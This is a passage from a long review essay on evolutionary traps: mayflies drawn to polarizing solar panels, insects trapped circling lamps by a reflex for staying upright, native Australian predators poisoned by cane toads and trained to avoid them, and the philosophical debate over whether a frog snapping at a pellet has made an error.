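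An experiment with solar panels gives some support to the idea that insects are judging water. For *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels*, Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016) laid shiny black glass and matte black glass on the same road near Budapest. In the evening shade, the matte glass's degree of polarization was about ten percentage points lower, yet it attracted four times as many mayflies. Mayflies that only wanted the strongest polarization should have preferred the shiny glass. The researchers point out that the angle of polarization varied slightly less across the matte glass, as it would across calmer water, and that the larvae of some mayflies need calm water.

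The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, though, and the difference in angle was small. They also used only one test surface of each type. Even if they are right about the angle, one could still say that mayflies seek evenly polarized light for its own sake. Any feature that indicates good water can be redescribed as the thing the insect wants, so adding more visual features will not settle the question.

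### Trays with and without water

A better experiment would vary whether water is present and keep the polarization the same. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*. They painted two trays green and lined two others with shiny steel, then filled one of each pair with water. With or without water, the green trays polarized up to about 80 percent of visible light, and the steel trays only about 20 percent.

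They placed these trays beside natural water at 20 sites in western Mexico and recorded 136 dragonflies and damselflies at them. Two of the four most common species showed no preference for any tray. A damselfly, *Telebasis salva*, tended to favour the green trays, but the evidence was weak, and the colour may have attracted it, since it normally perches on plants. Seven female water beetles died in the dry steel tray, which got as hot as 51.6 °C. That tray was one of the least polarizing of the four, so strong polarization cannot have attracted them.

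The most informative insect was a female wandering glider dragonfly (*Pantala flavescens*), which laid eggs in both trays that held water, including the steel one. The observers did not report any eggs in the dry green tray. A female seeking strong polarization should have laid eggs in the green tray and not in the steel one. But she was a single insect, and nearly all the others were males perching, patrolling or fighting. A male that defends a tray may be waiting for females rather than assessing water.

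The researchers also tested whether insects in more built-up places had evolved to resist artificial polarizers. They used the number of cars visible in satellite images as a rough measure of polarized light pollution, and chose four localities with 0, 10, 137 and 257 cars. They found no clear change in behaviour as the number of cars increased. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues suggest that the traps may kill too few insects to drive much evolution, that the susceptible species may already have disappeared, or that dragonflies may rely on other cues when they choose where to breed. The study could easily have missed a real difference, because it had only one locality at each pollution level and none of the four most common species was present in every locality.

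Kriska and colleagues' mayflies behaved differently from the dragonfly. Some water insects land on an unsuitable surface and soon leave, but these mayflies touched the dry road several times and then laid their eggs on it. The researchers suggest that the strong visual cue suppressed signals from the other senses. That would be a perceptual fault if the suppressed signals included one from the feet or abdomen that the surface was dry. But a mayfly that sought polarized light itself, or one that could not sense dryness, would also stay.

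Researchers could offer egg-laying mayflies water in a black tray and dry black glass with the same polarization. If females visited both but laid eggs only in the water, they would be using polarization to find something else. If they laid eggs on both, the researchers would need to find out whether mayflies can feel that a surface is dry, perhaps by testing whether they respond to dryness at other times. Learning is unlikely to help, since adults of the Danube species die within hours.

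A further experiment could test water quality against polarization. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues cite work on another damselfly, *Ischnura elegans*, which prefers to lay in water that has held plankton or young of its own species. Researchers could put such water in a pale tray and tap water in a black one. Females that seek good water might choose the pale tray despite its weaker polarization, while females that seek only polarization would choose the black one. A choice of the pale tray would at least show that the insect seeks something besides polarization, though, as with the turtles and the dunes, it could reflect two separate attractions, with smell the stronger, rather than a search for good water.

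### Making solar panels less attractive

Conservationists can reduce the harm by changing the light that panels reflect, even without knowing which explanation is right. For example, they can divide the black surface with thin white lines, which hardly polarize light. The review *Exploiting common senses* reports that panels in one study became 10 to 26 times less attractive when their surface was broken up. White grids also cover part of the panel, which reduces its energy output. Száz and colleagues put the loss at about 1 percent, while a summary by Enviweb gives about 1.8 percent for the panel in the original study of white grids.

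Forgan and colleagues tested two explanations for why the lines work. Insects might judge a surface by the share of it that polarizes light, which the researchers call "visual averaging", or they might avoid surfaces that are broken into small patches. The researchers painted white lines on black trays of oil so that the lines either divided the black area completely or left it connected. Covering 2.2 percent of the tray in white reduced the catch of long-legged flies, the most common family, by 57.6 percent, and dividing the black area made no detectable difference for these flies. For the other aquatic flies, dividing the black area reduced catches when the lines covered 2.2 percent of the tray but increased them when the lines covered 6.5 percent.

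Forgan and colleagues conclude that long-legged flies use visual averaging, but this is hard to reconcile with the size of the drop. If a black tray polarizes nearly all of the light it reflects, painting 2.2 percent of it white lowers the average by only about two percentage points. At the top of the range, two of Robertson and colleagues' trays differed by twelve points, yet the more polarizing one caught no more long-legged flies, and in some comparisons fewer. Among the trays with lines, the amount of white had no significant effect. The flies may be responding to the presence of lines, perhaps because open water doesn't have any.

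Anti-reflective coatings have had less consistent results. In Száz and colleagues' experiments, shiny glass in sunshine attracted 3.4 to 5.6 times as many horseflies as matte glass, depending on whether the observers counted circling, touching or landing. In the shade, mayflies preferred the matte glass, and non-biting midges visited both kinds equally. Száz and colleagues therefore recommend combining coatings with white grids and keeping panels away from rivers and lakes.

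Other coatings may do better. *Horsefly reactions to black surfaces* (2020) found that a matte black surface did not attract horseflies until the researchers covered it with glass. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* (Fritz, Horváth and colleagues, 2020) described textured coatings, copied from living things, that remove almost all of a panel's polarized light pollution.

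The effect on wild populations is still unknown. Száz and colleagues wrote in 2016 that there was no direct evidence that polarized light pollution had caused any population to decline. Forgan and colleagues add that nobody has measured how many aquatic insects come to installed solar panels. Many panels have pale grid lines for engineering reasons, so they may attract fewer insects than the plain black surfaces in the experiments.

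## Flying insects that circle lamps

Moths, beetles and flies gather around lamps at night, but recordings of their flight show that most of them are not heading for the lamp, at least once they are close. In this they seem to differ from turtle hatchlings, which crawl to lamps, and mayflies, which land on roads. For those animals, it makes sense to ask what they take the lamp or the road for.

### The older explanations

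In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) list four popular explanations, which predict different flight paths. One is that insects fly to a lamp to escape, as they might fly towards a gap in the leaves. If so, they should fly straight to it, as they would if light simply attracted them. Another is that they seek the lamp's heat, which should also lead them straight to it. But LED lamps give off almost no infrared radiation and still trap large numbers of insects.

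The best-known explanation is that insects mistake the lamp for the moon. The moon is so far away that its direction hardly changes as an insect moves, so an insect can fly straight by keeping the moon at a constant angle. A nearby lamp changes direction quickly as the insect passes, and the same rule then produces a spiral. If the angle between the insect's course and the lamp is α, each full loop multiplies its distance from the lamp by

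e^(−2π cot α).

At 80 degrees this is about 0.33, so an insect that starts three metres away is one metre away after one loop. (At more than 90 degrees it would spiral outwards.) It should also keep the lamp on the same side of its body.

Finally, the lamp might dazzle eyes that have adapted to the dark. If so, insects should fly erratically or crash, with no consistent relation to the lamp's position.

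### What the recordings show

Fabian and colleagues filmed wild insects in Costa Rica with pairs of high-speed cameras to reconstruct their flights in three dimensions. Their 477 videos cover ten orders of insects, though most show moths or butterflies. Near lamps, the insects flew in three unusual ways: some orbited the lamp at a steady speed, some climbed steeply until they stalled, and others turned upside down above the lamp and dived to the ground.

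In the laboratory, the researchers glued a tiny frame of reflective markers to each insect's back and let it fly in a tent two metres across. Infrared cameras recorded its position and which way its body was tilted. The researchers recorded 538 flights from 27 insects: dragonflies of two species, yellow underwing moths and atlas moths.

These insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp with their backs tilted towards it, and few flew directly at it. On a scale from −1 (back tilted directly away from the lamp) to 1 (directly towards it), each kind of insect averaged between 0.79 and 0.84. For the common darter, one of the dragonflies, the figure was 0.17 with the lamp off. Darters typically banked by about 12 degrees under an evenly lit ceiling and 44 degrees near a lamp. Blinded insects would not tilt so consistently.

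Flying at right angles to the lamp fits moon navigation better than escape, because an insect holding a compass angle close to 90 degrees would also fly in near-circles. To test moon navigation, the researchers hung two ultraviolet lamps outdoors and switched from one to the other while an insect was circling. In 37 trials the insect began to circle the new lamp, and in 25 of these it reversed direction, which put the lamp on its other side. An insect using the lamp as a compass should keep it on the same side. More than half of the 37 were day-flying butterflies, but nine of the 12 night-flying noctuid moths also reversed.

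### How a reflex for staying upright traps an insect

Most flying insects keep their backs turned to the brightest part of their surroundings, a behaviour called the dorsal light response. Biologists had seen it in tethered insects long before 2024, but its role in free flight was unclear. *Modeling visual-based pitch, lift and speed control strategies in hoverflies* (2018) describes its contribution to stabilising flight as an open question.

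The response is useful because a small insect has few other ways to tell which way is up. In slow flight, its hanging legs could indicate the direction of gravity, but during fast turns gravity is hard to separate from the insect's own acceleration. Other sense organs mostly measure how fast the body is rotating, not how far it has tipped. But the sky is normally brighter than the ground, even at night. If a gust rolls an insect to the left, the sky shifts towards its right side, and it rolls back until the sky is over its back again.

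A flapping insect pushes itself mainly in the direction its back faces, and slightly forwards. When it is level, this force holds it up. When a lamp is beside it and brighter than the sky, it banks towards the lamp, and part of the force now pulls it sideways in that direction. Its forward motion carries it past the lamp while the sideways pull bends its path, much as a string bends the path of a ball swung in a circle. If it holds its height, the radius of the turn is

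r = v² / (g tan θ),

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of bank. At two metres a second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 40 centimetres. As the insect moves round, the direction of the lamp changes and its tilt changes to match, so it can keep circling.

After an insect passes under a lamp, the light is above and behind it. To turn its back to the light, the insect pitches its nose up, so it climbs, loses speed and stalls. If it flies over the lamp, it has to turn upside down to keep its back to the light, and its wings then push it towards the ground. Once below the lamp, it often rights itself, climbs and turns over again.

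Fabian and colleagues simulated an insect to test whether this reflex would be enough to trap one. The simulated insect turned its back towards the lamp at a speed proportional to how far it was from facing that way. Similar rules of different strengths pulled it upright and kept its body in line with its flight. With the same settings but different starting positions, it orbited, stalled or turned over. The researchers also ran 300 five-second simulations with random settings. With the reflex on, the insects on average got neither closer to the lamp nor further away over the last three seconds, while with it off they typically moved away at 1.85 metres a second. The simulation leaves out most of the physics of real flight, so it shows that the reflex could produce these paths but doesn't rule out other contributing causes.

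### Moving the light

The reflex also implies how insects should fly when light comes from different directions. Fabian and colleagues' field videos include several arrangements of ultraviolet light, and a single video could show more than one kind of unusual flight.

| Light source | Videos | With orbiting | With stalling | With inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bulb facing down | 125 | 96 | 82 | 83 |
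| Bulb facing up | 83 | 16 | 38 | 44 |
| Upright tube | 127 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| Lit white sheet on the ground | 46 | 0 | 1 | 42 |
| Lit white sheet overhead | 55 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The comparison between the two sheets is the most informative. Insects that flew over the bright sheet on the ground nearly always turned upside down, and many crashed. Under the overhead sheet, which resembled a bright sky, they flew fairly directly along the lit corridor and didn't gather near the bulb. An insect attracted to light should have flown up to the overhead sheet.

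The researchers repeated the comparison with small insects in a clear box 20 centimetres wide. When ultraviolet light came from above, the insects flew steadily up to the lid, a result that on its own would fit either attraction or escape. All but one of the kinds tested tipped over and crashed soon after take-off when the light came from below. Flies did not crash over a white LED, so for them the colour of the light matters as well as its direction.

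### Insects that did not fit

Fruit flies were the exception in the box and flew normally whichever direction the light came from. *Flight in the dark* (Maya, Lerner and colleagues, 2026) suggests how they might fly without light. The researchers turned off the lights while insects were in the air. Fruit flies and mosquitoes kept flying for at least the quarter of a second that the cameras recorded, whereas honey bees crashed in all 217 recorded events, typically starting to fall after about a tenth of a second. Flies and mosquitoes have more sensitive eyes than honey bees, and they have halteres, small organs that measure rotation like a gyroscope.

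But halteres cannot fully explain why light from below did not affect fruit flies, because the other flies in Fabian and colleagues' box also had halteres, and they crashed. An insect can briefly estimate its tilt by adding up its rotations, but errors soon accumulate. Halteres may therefore help a fly through a brief loss of light without protecting it from light from the wrong direction.

Oleander hawkmoths also flew level over upward-facing lamps. Fabian and colleagues recorded 71 flights by three moths, which tilted their backs towards the lamp barely more than a darter did in darkness. Yet lamps outdoors readily trap this species. The researchers suggest that hawkmoths may suppress the reflex in some states, such as while feeding, or that the reflex may respond only to certain wavelengths.

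There is also evidence that some insects do approach lamps. In indoor tests described in *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* (2025), about a third of the male moths flew directly towards the lamp, but only one of 121 females that were not laying eggs did. A reflex for staying upright should work in both sexes, though females that seldom flew would have had little chance to show it. In *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light* (2023), Jägerbrand, Andersson and Nilsson Tengelin put wax moths one at a time in a dark box with a lamp at one end. None flew directly to the lamp, but they walked on it more often when it was brighter. Walking moths don't steer by banking, so this looks like ordinary attraction.

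### How insects come near the lamp

The laboratory recordings mostly covered flight within half a metre of the lamp, and the field cameras covered a space about two metres across. Fabian and colleagues did not test what brings insects that close. A lamp may trap only insects that happen to pass nearby, or it may change the course of insects further away.

Radar tracking suggests few moths fly to a lamp from a distance. According to the University of Würzburg's *Light Pollution Disturbs Moths Even in the Dark* (2024), Jacqueline Degen and colleagues released 95 moths at the centre of a ring of six street lamps, each 85 metres away. Only 4 percent flew to a lamp, but the moths' paths were more curved than normal even outside the lit area. The effect also depended on whether the moon was above the horizon, which the researchers cannot yet explain.

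*Towards Insect-Friendly Road Lighting* (2021) cites other estimates of a lamp's reach, over 20 metres for moths and over 40 metres for mayflies and caddisflies. Fabian and colleagues point out that a distant lamp can still be brighter than the night sky, so the same reflex might steer insects towards it. Lamps may also disturb a real celestial compass at long range, though this doesn't explain the circling. These effects don't always bring insects closer. *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (2025) reports that migrating fall armyworm moths headed away from the brighter part of a sky lit by distant lamps.

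The number of insects around a lamp depends on how long they stay as well as how many arrive. In *Severe and widespread reductions in night-time activity of nocturnal moths*, Briolat, Galloway and colleagues (2026) kept 843 moths of 23 species overnight in outdoor chambers. White LED light at 10 lux, roughly the level just below a street lamp, reduced their activity by an average of 85 percent. Moths that land near a lamp may therefore stay there for hours, for reasons unrelated to how they tilt in flight. Jägerbrand and colleagues found no such reduction in wax moths, but they watched each moth for only ten minutes after turning on the light.

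Biologists still disagree about how much the reflex explains. In *Which way is up?* (Science News Explores), Florian Altermatt, an evolutionary biologist not involved in the 2024 study, calls its explanation the first "satisfying answer" to the question. Reinhard, Dietenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Citizen science reveals temporally structured insect attraction and mitigation efficacy*, cite the same study but call flight to light "still a riddle" and add that it may differ between species. The reflex explains circling and crashing close to a lamp very well, but it is much less certain that it explains how most of the insects got there.

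### Was the insect pursuing anything?

Someone who only counted insects in a trap would conclude that the lamp attracted them, and might then ask whether they mistook it for the moon or simply liked light. For an insect caught in an orbit, neither is right. It stays near the lamp because of how it holds its body, and its path and tilt reveal this where its position alone does not. So before asking whether perception or the goal is at fault, we should check in the details of the movement that the animal is pursuing something. (Researchers have a more formal version of this check for game-playing agents.)

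Fabian and colleagues attribute the circling to the insect misperceiving which way is up. As with the thirsty agents, though, the insect may just be keeping brightness over its back, with no goal of being upright. Hoverfly experiments described by Maya and colleagues count somewhat against this objection. When researchers dropped hoverflies upside down, the flies crashed more often in the dark or with light from below, but under most conditions they could roll upright using what their legs had sensed before the drop. Light therefore seems to be one of several cues that hoverflies use to stay upright, although separate reflexes could produce the same behavior.

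If the fault is in the insect's sense of which way is up, the remedy is to change where the light comes from. Fabian and colleagues recommend fewer unshielded and upward-facing lamps and less reflection from the ground. Sideways light also matters because it can make a passing insect bank. In *Glare more than uplight attracts flying insects to artificial lights*, Seymoure, Deitsch and colleagues (2026) tested different degrees of shielding in a dark desert and found that glare drew more insects than upward light did.

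Reinhard and colleagues tested shielded lamps on a lakeside road in a German village. Traps at ordinary sodium lamps caught 1,198 insects, while those at shielded LED lamps, which lit the road about as brightly, caught 511, or 57 percent fewer. The lamps also differed in spectrum, but the researchers argue that the LEDs' broader spectrum should, if anything, have affected insects more. The result doesn't confirm the reflex, because a shield would also hide the lamp from insects that were attracted to it. If the reflex is the cause, shielding may work less well over pale ground, which the lamp still lights and which may act like the white sheet that turned insects upside down.

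## Predators that eat poisonous toads

A northern quoll that attacks a cane toad clearly wants the toad, whereas an insect circling a lamp may not be pursuing anything. Quolls are cat-sized Australian marsupials that eat insects, lizards, frogs, small mammals and fruit. People brought cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland in 1935 to control beetles in sugar cane, and the toads have since spread across the tropical north. Their poison is very different from anything in native frogs, and an adult toad can kill a large predator within minutes. Ward-Fear and Shine (2024), in *We can't eradicate deadly cane toads*, report that many populations of the yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard, have fallen by more than 90 percent.

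The predators in this evolutionary trap find toads easily and attack them competently, but they wrongly treat them as food. Of the animal cases, this is the closest to a faulty goal with working perception. The fault could still be perceptual if a quoll mistakes the toad for a native frog. It could also be a false belief if the quoll wants nourishing food and expects a toad to provide it. Biologists have trained predators to refuse toads, and the results help to test whether predators mistake toads for native frogs.

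### Why predators rarely learn from an adult toad

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* divides learning into four stages: an animal perceives a cue, responds to it, experiences an outcome, and adjusts its behaviour. A quoll that attacks an adult toad has perceived the cue and responded to it, but the poison kills the quoll before it can adjust.

Smaller predators, such as fish, frogs and small marsupials, usually get sick rather than die, according to the biologist Rick Shine in Australian Geographic's *Native fish have outsmarted cane toads*. In *A small dasyurid predator (Sminthopsis virginiae) rapidly learns to avoid a toxic invader*, Webb, Pearson and Shine (2011) offered toads to a few red-cheeked dunnarts, a kind of small marsupial. All of them attacked the first toad they met, and most ate it from the snout, away from the large poison glands. They learned to avoid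 toads after one or two encounters and still refused them when the study ended at 22 days.

Learning can also fail because the harm comes too late. A frog that lays her eggs in a pond and leaves will never find out that the pond dried up before her tadpoles matured. An animal that catches a disease from another may not connect the illness with the meeting. Even when the harm comes quickly, animals whose food has always varied in quality may attribute several bad meals to chance.

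Poisoning is easier to learn from, because animals have evolved to connect a taste with the sickness that follows. This learning, called conditioned taste aversion, can take just one bad meal. The main difficulty for a predator is surviving its first toad, so conservationists try to make sure that toad is small.

### Quolls that met a small toad before release

For *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator* (2010), O'Donnell, Webb and Shine worked with 62 young quolls raised in captivity. They trained half by giving each a dead toad laced with thiabendazole, a drug that causes nausea. The toads weighed less than two grams, too small to kill a quoll. A day or two later, they offered small live toads to quolls from both groups. Four untrained males attacked, while one trained male bit its toad and let it go unharmed. No female in either group attacked. The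 comparison is a little uneven because the untrained quolls' toads were kept behind mesh so that those quolls would stay untrained.

The researchers then put radio collars on all the quolls and released them where toads were common. Within hours, they saw four untrained quolls attack large toads, convulse and die. Toads killed at least five of the 17 untrained males and two of the trained ones. Both groups came across similar numbers of toads, so the trained males probably survived better because they behaved differently.

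O'Donnell and colleagues estimated daily survival rates of 0.88 for trained males and 0.58 for untrained males. For females, the rates were 0.94 and 0.84. These "apparent" survival rates count animals that permanently left the area as losses. At a daily rate of 0.58, fewer than one male in 200 would remain after ten days, which is far worse than the number of bodies found suggests. The benefit to females is also harder to attribute to the toad training, because the researchers confirmed no toad poisonings among females in either group.

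### Teacher toads for monitor lizards

Wild monitors are harder to train one at a time, but scientists and Indigenous rangers have done it. They offered small live toads to monitors on a floodplain and tracked the lizards for 18 months as adult toads moved in. NESP Resilient Landscapes Hub's *No second helpings* reports that half of the trained lizards had avoided eating toads by the end. Only one of 31 untrained lizards survived longer than 110 days, according to Country Needs People's *Indigenous rangers and scientists teach reptiles to avoid toads*.

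Ward-Fear and Shine then tried the method on whole populations in the Kimberley region of Western Australia. With rangers and government staff, they collected female toads that were about to lay, and moved the eggs or tadpoles to places that adult toads would reach within a few months. According to Scientific American's *Releasing Baby Cane Toads Teaches Predators to Avoid Toxic Adults*, they released about 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads at three of seven sites over two wet seasons. They counted monitor lizards before and after the adult toads arrived, using cameras pointed at punctured tins of sardines.

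At the four untreated sites, monitor numbers fell by up to 94 percent. At the treated sites, they ended at 35 to 140 percent of their earlier levels (Molloy, 2024, *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*). Ward-Fear and Shine describe the treated populations as still abundant, but a site at 35 percent has lost nearly two thirds of its lizards. With only seven sites, other local differences may also have contributed, but the earlier tracking makes it likely that learning caused much of the benefit.

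Ward-Fear and Shine hope that one release will be enough, because toads breed after they arrive and their young can teach the next generation of lizards. But *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* (Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine, 2020) describes yellow-spotted monitors as still rare in areas with toads, where young toads should be plentiful. A related species, the lace monitor, has survived the invasion much better. In earlier tests, every yellow-spotted monitor that was new to toads ate a second toad when offered one, but no lace monitor did, so slow learning may be part of the problem.

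### Could the predators already recognise a toad?

If a quoll can't tell toads from frogs, one bad experience with a toad should put it off both. If it gives up toads but still eats frogs, it must be able to tell them apart. Successful training is therefore evidence about perception only if the experimenters also offer other food. O'Donnell and colleagues offered their captive quolls only toads.

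Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with freshwater crocodiles in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*. They removed the most poisonous parts from dead toads and injected the rest with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They hung these baits over the water for five nights, with chicken necks beside them on the first and last nights. This table shows the result at an isolated waterhole with many crocodiles.

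| Bait | Eaten on night 1 | Eaten on night 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Toad | 96% | 26% |
| Chicken | 92% | 76% |

The crocodiles ate less of both baits, but the fall was 16 percentage points for chicken and 70 for toad. The fall for chicken roughly reflects the effect of being full or warier of baits, so most of the change was specific to the toad baits. However, lithium chloride is salty and the researchers did not offer toad without it, so the crocodiles may have learned to avoid salty baits rather than toads. Ward-Fear and colleagues think this is unlikely, because crocodiles swallow such prey quickly and the ones they studied are used to brackish water.

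A more serious objection is that training may improve an animal's perception as well as lower the value it places on toads. After a toad makes it ill, the animal might start to notice a smell it had ignored. Its original mistake would then have been at least partly perceptual, even though it can now tell toads from frogs.

Animals that have never met a toad provide the best evidence on this. Pettit and colleagues offered wild monitor lizards a toad leg alongside safe food, such as chicken or sardines. In places without toads, about 40 percent of the lizards refused the leg but readily ate other food, so they could tell the two apart without any training. (In places with toads, none ate the leg. Some of that difference may be inherited, since the offspring of quolls from such places are also less likely to eat toad.) The lizards that ate both foods may also have noticed the difference and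 not cared. So may the crocodiles in *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey*, which were new to toads and took toad and chicken baits equally often.

Toads are easier to tell from chicken than from native frogs, though. Webb, Brown and colleagues (2008) tested planigales, another small marsupial, in *A native dasyurid predator (common planigale, Planigale maculata) rapidly learns to avoid*. Ninety percent of the planigales attacked toads, and most of these survived and then refused toads for up to 28 days. But they also avoided native frogs for up to nine days, and only gradually learned to tell frogs from toads by chemical cues. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports a similar effect in rainbowfish, where those from waters with cane toads attacked fewer native tadpoles as well as fewer toad tadpoles.

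The planigales support the objection, at least for toads and frogs. They seem to have learned first that this sort of animal is bad to eat, and later which ones are. They may instead have been able to smell the difference all along but avoided frogs until they had tried one again safely. Researchers could check by giving an untrained planigale the scent of a native frog until it stops sniffing, then switching to the scent of a toad. If it starts sniffing again, it can tell the two apart before any toad has made it ill. If it doesn't, it may be unable to smell the difference or may just not be interested.

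### Lessons that failed or faded

A predator that learns to avoid toads has to avoid all the ones that could kill it without also rejecting too much safe prey. Some animals generalise well to the more dangerous toads. Greenlees and Shine, in *Ontogenetic shift in toxicity of invasive cane toads facilitates learned avoidance*, found that native frogs that had met toad tadpoles later avoided young toads, which contain more poison.

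In *Eliciting conditioned taste aversion in lizards*, Ward-Fear, Thomas and colleagues (2017) fed captured monitor lizards sausages made of toad flesh and lithium chloride. The lizards soon avoided live toads, but after release they survived no longer than untrained ones. Monitors that had met live young toads in the wild survived longer. The researchers attribute this to the more realistic lesson, but the sausage-trained lizards had also been in captivity, which may have contributed to the difference.

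Trained quolls have died in Kakadu National Park too. The Australian Department of Agriculture reports that project staff released 22 trained quolls and seven untrained ones there in 2016. Toads seemed to kill few of the trained quolls at first, but only three were alive at the site after three weeks. Dingoes seem to have killed more quolls than toads did, and even perfect training to avoid toads would not have protected quolls from dingoes. The following year staff released nine trained quolls, and toads are thought to have killed five of them. Cremona and colleagues (2017), in *High mortality and small population size prevent population recovery*, monitored a Kakadu population that had received trained quolls and found that it did not recover.

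The crocodile study suggests that the lesson can fade. When the researchers returned to one gorge after a year, crocodiles again ate many toad baits at first, but stopped eating them faster than they had the year before. Some had probably forgotten the lesson and relearned it quickly. The researchers could not identify individual crocodiles, so untrained ones may also have taken some of the early baits.

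Deaths also rose again in another gorge. Rangers found 60 dead crocodiles there in 2019 and 63 in 2020, about 30 percent of the local population each year. They found 12 in 2021, the year of the baiting, and 21 in 2022, when nobody put out new baits. At a nearby site that never had baits, about 40 percent died in each of the last two years. Baiting probably helped, but nine of the 12 deaths in 2021 came before it had finished, so fewer crocodiles may have been dying that year anyway.

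### Does the attack depend on what the prey is worth?

An animal may learn that toads are bad and still attack one out of habit. Psychologists test for this with outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used on rats in a 1981 paper, *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received another kind whether or not they pressed it. The researchers then used lithium chloride to make some rats averse to the food they had earned and others averse to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again without giving them any food.

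Rats that had come to dislike the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Pressing produced nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that it now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with the food's new, lower value. If pressing had been a habit triggered by the sight of the lever, both groups should have pressed equally. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more practice did keep pressing for food they had come to dislike.

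The toad experiments don't separate the action from the food in this way. A trained quoll meets a real toad, so the smell can stop it at the last moment even if it approached out of habit. Many of the trained quolls sniffed their toad before rejecting it. Male quolls, however, tend to attack large unfamiliar frogs without sniffing them first, so the two trained males that toads killed may have bitten before the smell could stop them. O'Donnell and colleagues offer two other explanations. The drug may not have made these males sick enough, or they may not have connected a large toad with the tiny one they had eaten. The first would mean that the toad's value to them had not changed, and the second that they did not recognise it.

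A devaluation test could show whether habit plays a part. Researchers could teach quolls to open one box for frog meat and another for mouse meat, then make them ill after they eat frog meat somewhere else. When the quolls return to the boxes, now empty and free of scent, those that act on the current value of the food should open the frog box less often, while those that act from habit should open both as often as before. The test would not show whether a quoll had originally valued frog meat as nourishment or for its own sake, because a quoll that opened the frog box less often might either expect to be ill or have come to dislike the taste.

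## Frogs that snap at pellets, and what behaviour alone can show

Some frogs will snap at an air-gun pellet if it flies past at the right speed and distance. The frog may have mistaken the pellet for a fly, or it may have correctly detected a small, dark, moving thing and wanted nothing more than that. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the frog has made a mistake, even though they agree on how it behaves and roughly on how its eye works. Their disagreement raises the question of whether there is always a fact about which fault occurred.

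### What the frog's eye responds to

A frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) studied the signals behind this behaviour in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* by recording from single fibres of the optic nerve while they used magnets to move small objects across the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye.

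Most of the fibres responded to either sharp edges, moving edges, dimming, or small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. The researchers called the last type convexity detectors. These fibres didn't respond when a dark square wider than their patch of view entered it edge first, but they responded well when it entered corner first. They barely responded to objects lighter than the background.

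The researchers also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's-eye view, in front of the eye, and the convexity detectors did not respond. The detectors responded strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Any small, dark object moving against its background could set off these fibres, whether it was a fly, a pellet or a speck of mud. Nothing in Lettvin and colleagues' recordings suggests that a frog could tell a fly from a pellet by sight, though they did not compare the two. A frog may well notice the difference once it has something in its mouth.

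### The disjunction problem

Suppose a brain signal represents whatever causes it. If both flies and pellets can cause the frog's signal, then the signal means "fly or pellet", and a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no error. Human error would disappear in the same way. Someone who takes crumpled paper for a cat would have correctly identified "a cat or crumpled paper". This is the disjunction problem, a name that an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* traces to the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

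The frog's evolutionary history suggests that the signal's function may be to detect flies, since flies fed the frog's ancestors and pellets didn't. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, objects that selection cannot distinguish between two descriptions of the same things. If all the "ambient black nuisances" around a pond are flies, a frog that catches the nuisances also catches the flies, and it leaves just as many offspring under either description.

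*Darwin and Disjunction* replies that a trait counts as the solution to an evolutionary problem only under some descriptions, and that biologists who study foraging rely on this. To explain why snapping benefited frogs, they have to mention food, because an object's being small and dark doesn't nourish a frog. That seems right as an explanation of the whole response, but the eye's part in it could still have been just to detect small dark things.

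In *A Tale of Two Froggies*, Allen argues that the "or" in "food or pellet" is a distraction. Nobody supposes that a frog uses its signal in logical reasoning, so the signal can't mean quite what the English phrase means. The real choice is whether the signal means "things that set off the signal" or "things that set off the signal and are nutritious".

### What the main theories imply about the frog

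Ruth Millikan starts from the part of the frog that uses the signal, the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, and it fed the frog's ancestors only when the signal coincided with food. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misperceived it. Similar reasoning implies that Cofnas's jackdaw, which courts humans, is mistaken.

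This theory may imply that the signal represents too much. For the frog to benefit from eating a fly, the fly also had to be free of disease and there had to be no hungry crow nearby, so the signal might have to represent those conditions too. Millikan answers that it can represent only conditions about which the frog's eye receives information. But a small dark moving shape is a fair sign of healthy food as well as of food, so it isn't clear that this answer rules out the extra conditions.

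Karen Neander instead bases the content of the frog's signal on what its eye can detect. Evolution could have selected the eye only for responses it was able to make, and the eye cannot respond to nutritional value. On Neander's theory, the signal represents something small, dark and moving, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. Frogs can still make perceptual errors, as when some with brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Neander also thinks it odd to say a healthy frog has made an error when its eye is working exactly as it evolved to. People with healthy brains often make mistakes, but they do so by drawing inferences, which this frog presumably doesn't do.

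Neander has to explain why the frog's visual system represents the moving object and not the pattern of light on the retina, since the eye responds to both. Neander answers that the eye evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics doubt that this answer is consistent with the rest of the theory.

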